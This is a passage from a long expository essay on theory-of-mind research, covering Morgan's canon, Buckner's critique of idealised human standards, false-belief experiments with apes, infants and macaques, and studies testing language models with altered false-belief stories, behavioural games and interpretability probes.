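The probability of the narrow list falls by more than half, and most of the lost probability goes to the broad rule. That is a fair picture of what the barrier tests have achieved. If a rule this broad counts as mindreading, as it probably does for Penn and Povinelli, the probability of mindreading rises from 52% to 79%. On a stricter definition, it rises only to 30%. The experiment is the same in both cases, and the results differ because the researcher defines mindreading differently.

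Simplicity can affect this calculation only through the starting probability, unless it also changes how well the hypotheses predict the data. A researcher who starts at 20% would pass 50% after three independent results of this strength, while one who starts at 5% would need six. Few apes are available and experiments often share a method, so six independent results are hard to obtain. A researcher who chooses a low starting probability therefore needs reasons specific to the animal. Morgan's evolutionary argument provides such reasons for ants, whose nervous systems he thought too different from ours for confident inference, but much weaker ones for apes.

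### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can wrongly credit an animal with a mental ability or wrongly deny that it has one. The first mistake has long been called anthropomorphism. Dewey reports that Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss proposed the term "anthropectomy" in 2014 for the second, denying animals human qualities. They suggested that scientists find this mistake more acceptable because it looks hard-nosed.

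Ordinary statistical tests also treat the two mistakes differently. Suppose ten chimpanzees each choose once between two cups, and each has a 70% chance of choosing correctly. By the usual standard, at least nine must choose correctly before the researcher may claim a preference. The experiment would therefore miss their ability about 85% of the time. If the chimpanzees were guessing, it would wrongly suggest an ability about 1% of the time. A null result from so small a group provides little evidence either way, but people easily remember it as a failure by the animals.

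Defenders of the canon say it corrects a natural tendency to see human thoughts everywhere. Dewey cites several critics, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, who think trained psychologists tend to err in the other direction because they want to keep humans special. If they are right, the canon makes an existing bias worse.

In 1999 de Waal recommended using human comparisons to develop testable ideas, while trying to see things from the animal's own perspective. Dewey illustrates this with rhesus monkeys that appear to smile at each other. Someone comparing them with humans would guess that a smiling monkey is happy. But the monkey then breaks off contact and retreats, which a happy monkey presumably wouldn't do, and researchers now think the expression signals submission. The guess was wrong, but checking it against the monkeys' behaviour led to a better one. This works only if researchers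 drop a guess that doesn't fit the behaviour.

Dewey thinks that an individual scientist has no good reason to prefer either bias, but that the field benefits when some researchers follow one and some the other. The history of the food competitions partly supports this. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees know what others see designed the experiments. Sceptics proposed that fear of a dominant's stare could explain the results, which led to the turn-taking game with cups.

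Morgan thought that underrating animals did little harm. Taking too low a view of a neighbour's motives may do him a grave social wrong, but Morgan saw no such practical consequence for an animal. Few people would now accept this without argument, since how people treat animals depends partly on what they think animals understand. The harm a mistake could do is a reason to act carefully, but it does not affect which hypothesis is true.

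### Judging animals by an idealised human

Both mistakes concern whether an animal meets a standard. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, argues that the standard itself is often wrong. A researcher may define an ability by an exaggerated picture of human performance and then find that animals lack it. Buckner calls this error "anthropofabulation", a combination of anthropocentrism (judging other minds by ours) and confabulation (making up flattering stories about ourselves).

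"Theory of mind" is a vague term, like "bald". Nobody has fixed how reliably an animal must track what others see before it counts as representing seeing. The requirement can't be perfect reliability, because humans don't have it. Low reliability also doesn't prove that an animal tracks badly. If missing the signs of a dominant animal's anger could be fatal, a subordinate does well to run away at the slightest sign, even though most of these are false alarms.

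Buckner thinks sceptics set the threshold for theory of mind at the highest human performance. Penn and Povinelli hold that the essence of theory of mind is the ability to reason explicitly about what a mental state causes across different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that humans don't use this ability in most everyday interactions, and that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". Buckner argues that a definition that excludes most human social interaction explains very little about humans either.

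People are also poor judges of their own minds. They give careful reasons for things they did on a whim and remember events that never happened. In a meta-analysis, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people tend to explain their own behaviour by beliefs and desires, and other people's by causes such as personality and background. Buckner suspects that researchers do something similar when they compare themselves with animals, describing their own behaviour as reasoning and the animals' as reacting to cues.

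Buckner finds the remedy in David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that any hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers credited the mind with subtler thought than animals, or even children and ordinary people, are capable of. Buckner derives a rule from this, which he calls Hume's Dictum. Under this rule, researchers should define a shared ability by what typical people do, including children, and should be as sceptical about human evidence as about animal evidence.

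One example comes from memory research. Some psychologists say that animals can't have episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, because it requires mentally replaying the experience. They test for it in humans by asking whether people "remember" an event or merely "know" that it happened. But people also report remembering events that never took place, so their reports don't prove that they are replaying anything. A researcher who accepts these reports from humans but demands stronger evidence from a bird is comparing the bird with an idealized human.

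Fair comparison also requires similar conditions. Buckner cites a 2007 review by Christophe Boesch, who found that nearly every comparison of theory of mind in chimpanzees and humans was unequal in some way. Experimenters compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, or tested children with members of their own species but chimpanzees with members of another. Unlike the apes, the children sometimes had their parents nearby. In 2008 Bulloch and colleagues reported that their chimpanzees passed some of the tests that Povinelli and Eddy's had failed, and suggested that more experience with humans had helped them.

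The Dictum doesn't conflict with the canon if the canon means only withholding judgement. Researchers use the Dictum to define an ability and the canon to decide whether an experiment has shown it. Buckner quotes Morgan's 1930 remark that anyone interpreting animals must learn to see his own mind at levels well below its best.

### Whether high standards are merely cautious

A sceptic may answer that a demanding standard is just caution. If researchers credit chimpanzees with mindreading only when they match the best human performance, they will at least make few false claims about chimpanzees.

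Caution normally means asking for better evidence before accepting a claim. A researcher can get it by testing more animals, adding inanimate controls or using a design the animals haven't met before. Making the definition more demanding changes the claim instead. If someone asks whether chimpanzees track what others see, and a sceptic finds that they can't reason about seeing in every possible context, the original question is still open because the sceptic tested a harder one. "Chimpanzees lack theory of mind" is also a claim that can be false, so a cautious researcher without the evidence to affirm or deny it should do neither.

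Applying the same standard to adults shows whether it is reasonable. Most adults looked first at the wrong box in the film with the two-coloured robot, and adults passed only one of the two false-belief versions in the remade toddler films. A researcher who required correct looks in every version would have to conclude that most adults don't understand belief. Nobody would conclude that, because adults can also explain what a mistaken person thinks. Apes and infants can't, so they have no way to make up for failing a strict standard on looking.

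Sceptics can reasonably reply that an ability is what someone can do at best, since a person who rarely speaks French may still speak it well. Humans can reason about beliefs in unfamiliar situations when they try, and perhaps no chimpanzee ever can. Buckner accepts that such a difference would be real and worth studying. He objects only to treating the highest human level as the sole genuine form of the ability. On his view, sceptics can still say that chimpanzees lack the human form of mindreading, but this doesn't contradict researchers who credit them with a simpler form.

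Hume's Dictum removes an unfair requirement, but the evidence that chimpanzees have the simpler form still has to come from the barrier and food experiments. It also doesn't justify a low standard. If researchers defined theory of mind by what six-month-olds do, many animals would have it and the term would mean little, but if they defined it by what twenty-year-olds do, only humans could have it. As a rough guide, Buckner suggests comparing animals with children too young to have had years of teaching and culture that no animal could receive.

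That guide changes how to interpret the false-belief game with the banana. Chimpanzees failed it and six-year-olds passed, but six-year-olds have had years of conversation about what people think. Three-year-olds are the fairer comparison, and they did no better than the chimpanzees. Anyone who takes the chimpanzees' failure as proof that they lack the concept of false belief should conclude the same about three-year-olds. Sceptics who think that children acquire the concept at around four can consistently accept that conclusion. Researchers who think three-year-olds fail because the game is too demanding should accept the same explanation for the chimpanzees.

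## The same dispute over language models' answers

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Unlike infants and apes, it can take the verbal false-belief test, because researchers can give it the story and the question in writing. When models began to answer correctly in 2023, psychologists disagreed about them much as they had about chimpanzees.

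### Two papers from 2023

Early that year the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested several models on written false-belief stories. GPT-3.5, made by the company OpenAI, got 93% right, about the level of a nine-year-old according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't simply recall old ones. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, report. (The two percentages come from different versions of the study, so they don't show that GPT-4 was the worse model.)

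Kosinski argued that either models now had a theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists had long used on children didn't measure one. He chose the first explanation.

Within weeks Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both. He kept Kosinski's stories but changed a detail in each so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. It still gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman also found that an extra space between two sentences flipped the model's answer about which snack Sam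 loves eating.

Ullman compares a language model to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would average these results and conclude that the machine has mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers. Ullman therefore gives a telling failure more weight than many successes. He also thinks researchers should start from a strong presumption that models lack a theory of mind, since people readily see minds where there are none. Washburn defended Morgan's canon on the same grounds in 1908.

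### Three hypotheses about a cat

In another of the stories, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back, not knowing what has happened. GPT-3.5 completed "John thinks that the cat is in the" with "basket", giving that word a probability of 98%.

According to the belief hypothesis, the model extracts from the text that John put the cat in the basket and was absent when Mark moved it. It then represents John as believing that the cat is still in the basket, and uses this to answer.

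A text-cue rule is a regularity in wording or story structure that lets a model answer correctly without representing the character's belief. For example, when an object moves from one container to another and the question is where someone thinks it is, the answer is the first container. A model could have learned this rule from the many retellings of the Maxi story.

Lurz's recipe gives a third hypothesis, the complementary rule, in which the model derives its answer directly from where John was, what he had in view and what anyone told him. The rule might be to name the container the cat was in when John last had a clear view of it, unless he has since accepted a report that the cat is somewhere else.

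The table shows which container each hypothesis predicts, first or second, for the original story and four of Ullman's alterations.

| Version of the story | Belief hypothesis | "Name the first container" | Complementary rule | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | First | First | First (98%) |
| Both containers are transparent | Second | First | Second | First (94%) |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks round the room | Second | First | Second | First (97%) |
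| Mark phones to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Second | First | Second | First (97%) |
| The question is what Mark thinks | Second | First | Second | First (99%) |

The alterations test the specific rule, because a model that named the second container in the last four rows would refute it. GPT-3.5 followed the rule in every row. But the belief hypothesis and the complementary rule have identical columns, so no answer to these stories, or to any further alteration, can favour one over the other. GPT-3.5's wrong answers count equally against both.

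### Wrong for the wrong reasons

A language model may give a wrong answer about a transparent bag because it lacks knowledge of the world, rather than because it misunderstands belief. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a 2025 study in which Pi and colleagues examined the errors that models make on Ullman's stories and traced many of them to this lack of knowledge. A model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, and it may not infer that anyone standing beside one can see the popcorn inside. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

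The explanation resembles the processing-load account of three-year-olds, and it has a similar weakness. A sentence stating that Sam can see the popcorn helps a model that tracks beliefs, but it also puts the right word next to Sam's name, where a simple text-cue rule could find it. Nor does the explanation cover the question about Mark, who moved the cat himself. (Ullman's wording may have misled the model there, since the story adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away.)

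Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, now think that altered stories add other demands, such as reasoning about materials. In a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered stories, though models did much worse than people. Turning a puppet show into text creates another difficulty, because a child watching the show decides what to attend to, whereas a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. A reader told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag may conclude that she has to rely on the label.

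### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Suppose a person observes an agent's actions, A, and uses some computation, f, to attribute mental states, M, to the agent. A model given the same actions uses a computation, f′, to produce an answer, M′. "Having" a theory of mind can mean that M′ matches M, which concerns behaviour, or that f′ matches f, which concerns computation.

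They illustrate the gap with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's or child's forehead. A subject that sees its reflection and touches its own forehead seems to recognise itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. This is also a way out of Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for one kind of subject and not for another.

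On their reading, most of the favourable evidence shows that models match people's answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from tests of whether models compute those answers as people do. Both sets of findings can be correct. In their view, researchers should investigate whether the computations are alike.

The two questions don't correspond exactly to the rich and lean interpretations. Psychologists still dispute whether f in people is a theory of minds, a simulation based on one's own decisions, or a direct mapping from visible features to mental states. If people sometimes use the direct mapping, a model that did the same would match their computation and still fit a fairly lean description.

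The robot follows a specific rule, which an experimenter could expose with a blue dot. If a robot behaved properly with every colour of dot and every mirror, it would be much less obvious that it had passed by a trick. The same is true of a language model that handled every alteration of the cat story.

A high score alone can't distinguish these cases, particularly if the test items have leaked into a model's training. Hu and colleagues call one version of this "training away". They imagine a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Each time it fails, its makers add the missing product. Its score rises as people keep testing it, but it never learns to multiply. A company that updates its model after each published failure could produce the same illusion of progress.

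### Where newer models stand

Most of the newer systems are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several, including GPT-5, on the standard stories and on altered versions of them. They wrote a new item for each of Ullman's principles, because his own items were public and might have entered the training data. The reasoning models were consistently more robust than earlier models to changes in wording and task. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. They also count a model as having a skill if it acts as if it does, so their study concerns behaviour, not computation.

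Another experiment measured the "curse of knowledge", the tendency for one's own knowledge to bias one's judgement of what others think. Birch and Bloom collected data from people on the same task in 2007. According to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned in every condition a probability of about 100% to the container that fitted the character's false belief. The older GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in another. GPT-5's answers are correct, but they don't reproduce the human bias that the task was built to detect.

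*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes leading models' performance as brittle. They match people on many tests, but simple changes to the format can make them fail, and a model that correctly states what someone believes doesn't always use that information when it acts. In *EnactToM* (2026), several models scored much higher on direct questions about beliefs than on tasks that required them to use the answers, the reverse of the gap that the early studies suggested in toddlers.

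Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this by reversing the false-belief task. The model receives a goal, such as making one character wrongly believe that an object is in a certain room, and must achieve it by moving characters and objects, without talking to anyone. Six models and a group of 40 people attempted 600 such tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to do better than the people, although its results varied more across settings. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief goals were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions about a finished story. GPT-5 did about equally well in both.

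The rule "name the first container" doesn't help with tasks like these, because they have no finished story to apply it to. A broader rule about who was in the room when something moved would still work. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so current systems would probably score higher.

### Forty-one models and 613 people

A large study of smaller models shows how researchers can test text-cue rules directly. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They had 12 scenarios like the cat story. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each scenario came in 16 versions, which varied four things:

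- whether David was present when the wine moved;
- whether the last sentence said where he "thinks" the wine is or where he "looks" for it;
- which place the passage mentioned first;
- which place it mentioned last.

In half of the 192 passages, the character sees the move, so a model that always named the original place would score 50%, as would one that always named the place mentioned last. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places as the next word. They also had answers from 613 people, who each completed one passage.

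Fourteen of the 41 models gave reliably different probabilities depending on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, while people scored 82.7%. Each tenfold increase in a model's size was associated with a gain of about eight points. Seven larger models that Trott and colleagues tested separately all responded to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4%. None of the 41 models' probabilities fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

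Both models and people also chose the original place more often when the verb was "thinks" than when it was "looks". Trott and colleagues suggest that people often say "he thinks" when they doubt that he is right, so the word is a cue to a false belief. The effect in people was in the middle of the range for models, so patterns of wording could explain it. By contrast, the models were only partly sensitive to what the character had seen, and none showed as large an effect as people did. The study included no closed commercial models, so it doesn't show whether a system like GPT-5 matches people on this measure.

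### Games against an opponent that adapts

A model tested with stories may have read similar ones. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two games instead. They compared 251 people with 2,099 copies of models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In the first game, the player is an employee who works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that learned from the player's choices over 150 rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned 0.55 on average and GPT-5 earned 0.53, which isn't a reliable difference. DeepSeek's model almost never worked and earned 0.36, but it improved to 0.50 when the researchers made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

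The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three opponents, each reasoning one step further than the last. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

The researchers also tried to infer how the players chose by fitting formulas to their moves. In one formula, the player repeats moves that have been rewarded. In another, the player tracks the opponent's habits, and in a third, the player also allows for how their own moves influence the opponent. The third fitted both people and GPT-5 best in the first game. Simulations based on it reproduced people's behaviour well, but they switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, different formulas fitted people and GPT-5 best. GPT-5 therefore did as well as people or better, but it isn't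 clear that it used the same method.

This comes closer than a story test to Hu and colleagues' question about computation. But a sceptic could still point out that the third formula takes only past moves as input, and could call its terms "expected effects of my moves" without mentioning beliefs. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a mechanistic explanation for models whose internals they can't inspect. The conditions also differed, since the models had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three or four seconds.

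### What carries over from infants and apes

The idea of a severe test also applies to language models. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs solves a familiar story 95% of the time, and one that has only absorbed the usual pattern solves it 90% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model tracks beliefs by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the chances are 90% and 30% on a newly altered story, a correct answer triples the odds.

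Researchers can also test lean rules one by one, more easily than they can with animals. A model might correctly say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where she left it, just because forks are usually in kitchens. An experimenter can check this by writing a version in which she leaves it in the bedroom.

Replication is also a problem with language models, but in a different form. Anyone can rerun a model on the same text, as long as the model is still available. OpenAI has retired the only model that Trott and colleagues tested in an earlier study. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend open models, which do not change. Running one model a thousand times is also not equivalent to testing a thousand subjects. Sohail and colleagues found so little variation among copies of a model that they could interpret individual differences only in people.

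Some of the defenders' arguments about apes don't apply to language models. Tomasello and Call complained that sceptics rarely showed where an animal could have learned a behaviour rule. A language model could have learned a text-cue rule from its training text, which very probably includes many versions of the Maxi story, psychologists' explanations of the right answer, and many novels about what people think. The argument from common descent doesn't apply either, because models share no ancestor with us from which they could have inherited mindreading.

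A model, unlike an infant or an ape, can also answer thousands of questions, but researchers lack questions that are new to every model. Ullman foresaw this problem and chose not to offer a systematic set of altered questions because developers could train a model to pass them.

The goggles test has no direct equivalent for a model trained only on text, because such a model has no visual experience to project onto others. Its training text also describes what blindfolds do to people, so a test with a familiar barrier would measure what the model learned from that text. The experiment itself would have to supply the experience. For example, researchers could show a system that accepts images some pictures through two unfamiliar filters, one of which blanks them out, and then ask it what another agent sees through each.

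### Are the critics unfair to models?

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner takes up three common criticisms of neural networks, the class of programs that includes language models, and accuses the critics of anthropofabulation. He discusses networks that recognise images and play Go, not chatbots.

Critics say that networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that the critics undercount the examples people get. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes takes in at least ten images a second, or 6,000 views, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks it fair to count what we would ordinarily call one example as tens of thousands.

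Critics also point to images that fool networks. One network labelled an image of a panda a gibbon, with 99% confidence, after a change too small for people to notice. Buckner answers that a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list could often guess the network's label for images that look meaningless. The network's label may reflect what the image resembles, while people say what they think it is.

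The third complaint is that nobody can see why a network decided as it did. Buckner answers that human decisions are opaque too.

The second reply is most relevant to the altered stories. Strachan's results show that people sometimes fail these too, so a critic who assumes they never would is comparing models with an idealised human. People also got about one in six of Trott's passages wrong. But GPT-3.5 still does much worse than real people on the altered stories, so Buckner's argument corrects the critics' standard of comparison without explaining away their evidence.

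A critic can also accept the fair standard and argue that lean interpretations are more likely to be right for models than for apes because of how models learn. Ullman observes that children receive orders of magnitude less input than a model and probably have differently structured minds, so a test that gives good evidence about a child can give poor evidence about a model. Buckner's way of counting narrows the gap in input for vision but not for language. The content of the text also matters more than the amount, because it can include descriptions of the experiments used to test the model, which no chimpanzee has read.

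This reply is convincing for familiar stories and for narrow text-cue rules. It is weaker for new tasks such as Slater and colleagues', where a model has to arrange who sees what. The same training also rewards tracking beliefs, since what a character thinks is often the best guide to the next sentence. Keller and Eisenmann argue that people misunderstand optimisation if they infer from the simple training objective that models merely memorise. They may be right, but this shows only that training could have produced belief tracking.

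The complementary rule gives the same answers as belief attribution, so testing a model on more stories can't show which one it uses. But researchers can examine the internal states of an open model while it answers. Until recently few did so, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes earlier work on theory of mind in language models as almost entirely behavioural.

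## What looking inside a brain or a model adds

The logical problem arises because a mindreader and a matching behaviour reader behave in the same way. But the processes that produce this behaviour may differ, so a researcher who could examine them might find out which one a subject uses. Neuroscientists have tried this with infants and monkeys. Researchers can go further with open language models because they can read and alter every internal state.

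### Seven-month-olds' brains

In adults and older children, thinking about what someone believes activates the temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. Hyde, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Organization of the Temporal–Parietal Junction for Theory of Mind*, looked for the same response in infants. They used near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a cap shines light through the scalp and, as the brain becomes more active, detects changes in the light that returns.

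Liu, Sánchez Hernández and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and described the films in *Comparing fixed-array and functionally-defined channel of interest approaches*. The films, made in three versions, show a puppet putting an object in a box and then moving it to another box while a person stands in the background.

1. The person watches the move, so she has a true belief.
2. She has turned her head away and misses the move, so she has a false belief.
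3. She misses the move, but the boxes are transparent, so she can see where the object is as soon as she turns back.

Each film ends with the person reaching into the correct box. The third version controls for the head turn, which by itself might interest infants.

The data came from 50 infants, about seven and a half months old on average, who took part in one of two experiments. At three of the six measuring points common to both experiments, each located over the temporo-parietal region, the response to the false-belief film was larger than the average response to the other two films. The largest difference was 0.54 standard deviations, and all three differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing six points.

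Infants provided only about two usable trials per film. When Liu and colleagues restricted the standard analysis to the 34 infants who had completed at least two full sets of films, the same three points showed the strongest effects, but none survived the correction. The smaller sample is probably the main reason none did, because the largest difference fell only to 0.47. The second experiment only partly reproduced the first under the standard analysis, but fully reproduced it when the researchers chose each infant's most responsive measuring point using that infant's other trials. Liu and colleagues took their time window and prediction from the published results, so their reanalysis isn't an independent test.

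Cognition and Culture's *What does the infant brain tell us about human Theory of Mind?* gives the rich interpretation. A 2015 study by Hyde's group had found that the region responds when adults freely watch such films, just as it does when they are asked directly about a false belief. If infants use the same region, the article argues, its activity may be the neural signature of false-belief attribution, and infants have no separate, minimal system. Hyde was more cautious and said the findings did not suggest that infants have a fully developed theory of mind in their first year, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

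However, the same region may have different functions at different ages. An infant who expects people to search where they last saw a thing also has to notice that the person missed the move, and the region might respond to that. The timing of the response also fits poorly with the belief reading. *Processing False Beliefs in Preschool Children and Adults* notes that in Hyde's studies, responses to the films differed only while the toy was being moved. This makes it unlikely that infants were only surprised by the successful reach at the end. But during the move, the person with the transparent boxes is mistaken too, since she hasn't yet turned back. Defenders of the belief reading could say that infants don't track a mistake that is about to be corrected, but that is an extra assumption.

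It is also unclear whether the infants predicted anything. *Longer looking to agent with false belief* points out that the study reported no matching data on looking or other behaviour. The evidence is better for preschool children. *Processing False Beliefs in Preschool Children and Adults* found a similar response over the right side of the brain in children as they answered spoken false-belief questions, and most of the children answered correctly.

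### Silencing part of a monkey's brain

Activity in a brain region during a task doesn't show that the subject needs that region for the task. In *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others' False-Belief-Driven Actions*, Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020) switched off a region to test whether the monkeys needed it.

Eight Japanese macaques first watched false-belief films similar to those used with toddlers and apes. In most of the films, the actor is behind a curtain or a wall when his target moves to another box and then leaves. In one, the target is a human opponent who hides in a box himself. The monkeys' first looks (p = 0.001) and differential looking scores (p = 0.026) both favoured the box where the actor should have expected the target.

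The researchers then injected a virus into the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain where the two halves meet. The virus made neurons there produce an artificial receptor that reduces their activity when the animal is given a particular drug. Four monkeys had injections on both sides and one on the left only. All five watched the films again after receiving the drug. For comparison, monkeys also watched the films when they had been given the drug but lacked the receptor, or had the receptor but were given salt water instead.

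In both comparison conditions, the monkeys favoured the box that matched the actor's belief. When the drug silenced the region, they had no reliable preference (p = 0.45 for first looks). They could still follow moving targets and remember where hidden ones were, so the drug hadn't simply made them inattentive.

The statistical support is weaker than this summary suggests, because finding a reliable preference in one condition but not in another doesn't show that the two conditions reliably differ. Hayashi and colleagues tested the difference directly. For first looks, p was 0.036 when they compared silencing to the drug alone, and 0.051 when they compared silencing to all the controls combined. For looking scores, neither comparison was close to significant (p = 0.19 and 0.15).

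Even a clear effect would have several explanations. In every film the silenced monkeys watched, the actor missed the move, so the monkeys had last seen the target go into one box while he should have expected it in the other. A monkey that could no longer set aside its own memory would lose the preference even if it still understood belief. Hayashi and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where those two places differ. Two other monkeys had watched films in which the actor saw the move and missed only the target's exit, so the two places were the same. Showing such films to silenced monkeys would help separate the explanations.

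Hayashi and colleagues argue that the region serves social cognition in particular, because some neurons there distinguish an animal's own behaviour from others'. But a monkey following a rule about where people last saw things would also have to keep track of another individual. The researchers leave open whether monkeys represent beliefs or only belief-like states.

### Reading a belief off a model's activations

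A language model divides text into tokens, which are roughly words, and processes them in dozens of successive layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. Researchers collect stories in which a character's belief is either true or false, and record the activations of one attention head at the end of each. If x is that list of numbers, the probe calculates

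p = σ(θ · x + b).

A probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight (the list θ), adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p is high for true beliefs and low for false ones. If the probe then classifies new stories correctly, the activations carry information about the character's belief.

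In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), an early study of this kind, researchers trained probes on every attention head in Mistral-7B, a small open model. One set of probes decoded whether a belief was true for the story's protagonist, and another decoded whether it was true for an "oracle" who knows everything in the story. Probes on many heads were accurate for the oracle, and some heads could distinguish all four combinations of true and false for the protagonist and the oracle. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and others that found similar information using stories written for single-neuron recordings in people.

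A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Someone could estimate how much fuel is in a car from how low it sits on its springs, but the engine doesn't use the car's height to run. The story includes who was in the room when the object moved, so a probe may be able to compute the belief from activations that merely preserve this information, even if the model never computes it.

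Choosing the best of many probes can also mislead. Suppose that 1,000 heads carry no information and researchers test one probe per head on 100 stories. Most will score about 50%, but the best will probably score about 66% by luck. Researchers therefore have to check the chosen heads on new stories, just as Liu and colleagues had to choose each infant's measuring point on one set of trials and test it on another.

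To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change it and see whether the model's answers change too. One method is to shift an attention head's activations in the direction that the probe associates with a true or a false belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) did this with models that take video, including LLaVA-Next-Video, using films set in a simple grid world. The researchers selected the heads with the most accurate probes and set the direction using the boundary between the probe's categories. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) instead selected the heads that were most sensitive across several tasks, and did not rely on the probe's weights alone for the direction.

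If changing a model's internal state changes its answers, some later part of the model must depend on that state. But a change that improves the model's score might only make it more likely to answer that people are mistaken. An intervention is more informative when a hypothesis predicts which new answer it will produce.

### Swapping one state for another

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made predictions of this kind. They tested three open models, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, on short stories with two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the question is what one of them believes is in one of the containers. If neither can see what the other does, the right answer about Carla and the cup is "coffee", and the right answer about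 Bob and the cup is "unknown". (The instructions tell the model to say "unknown" when a character is unaware.)

Prakash and colleagues think the model answers in two steps, each of which they call a lookback.

1. While reading the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee" it stores the labels "second character" and "second container" together with "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their labels to the end of the text, finds the place where they match, and retrieves "second drink".
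2. It then uses "second drink" to find the word itself, and answers "coffee".

They tested this with interchange interventions, which copy an internal state from one run of the model into another. In the second story, the order is reversed and the drinks are new, so Carla fills her cup first, with tea. The researchers copied the state at the last token of this story into the same position while the model processed the first story, whose correct answer is "coffee".

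In Llama-3-70B, copying the state from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the state contained the drink itself. Copying the state from between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions but is what the researchers' hypothesis had predicted. At those layers the copied state encodes only "first drink", and the model looks up the first drink in the story it is reading. A model that had memorised a pattern of answers would not be expected to answer "beer".

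Other swaps tested the first step. When the team exchanged the states stored at the two drinks, using a version of the story with its sentences in the opposite order, the model answered with the other drink. This worked at layers 33 to 38. The team also searched for smaller parts of each state that had the same effect. Because the search selected parts that produced the predicted answer, it could have favoured the hypothesis. Copying whole states didn't depend on the search, and it gave the same results.

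A second set of stories states who can see whom, for example "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The correct answer is then that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues swapped the model's states between a story in which Bob can't see Carla and one in which he can, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Swapping only the states at the sentence about visibility worked at layers 10 to 23, and swapping only those at the question and after it worked after layer 31. Between those ranges neither swap was enough alone, but swapping both worked from layer 10 onwards. This suggests that the model stores a marker for "Bob can see Carla" at the visibility sentence and later uses it to fetch information about Carla.

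This is better evidence about how a model gets its answers than any score on a story test could be. But the team ran the experiments on 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The stories follow a fixed template, though the researchers report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a separate collection of stories, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the template.

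### One state, many cues, many responses

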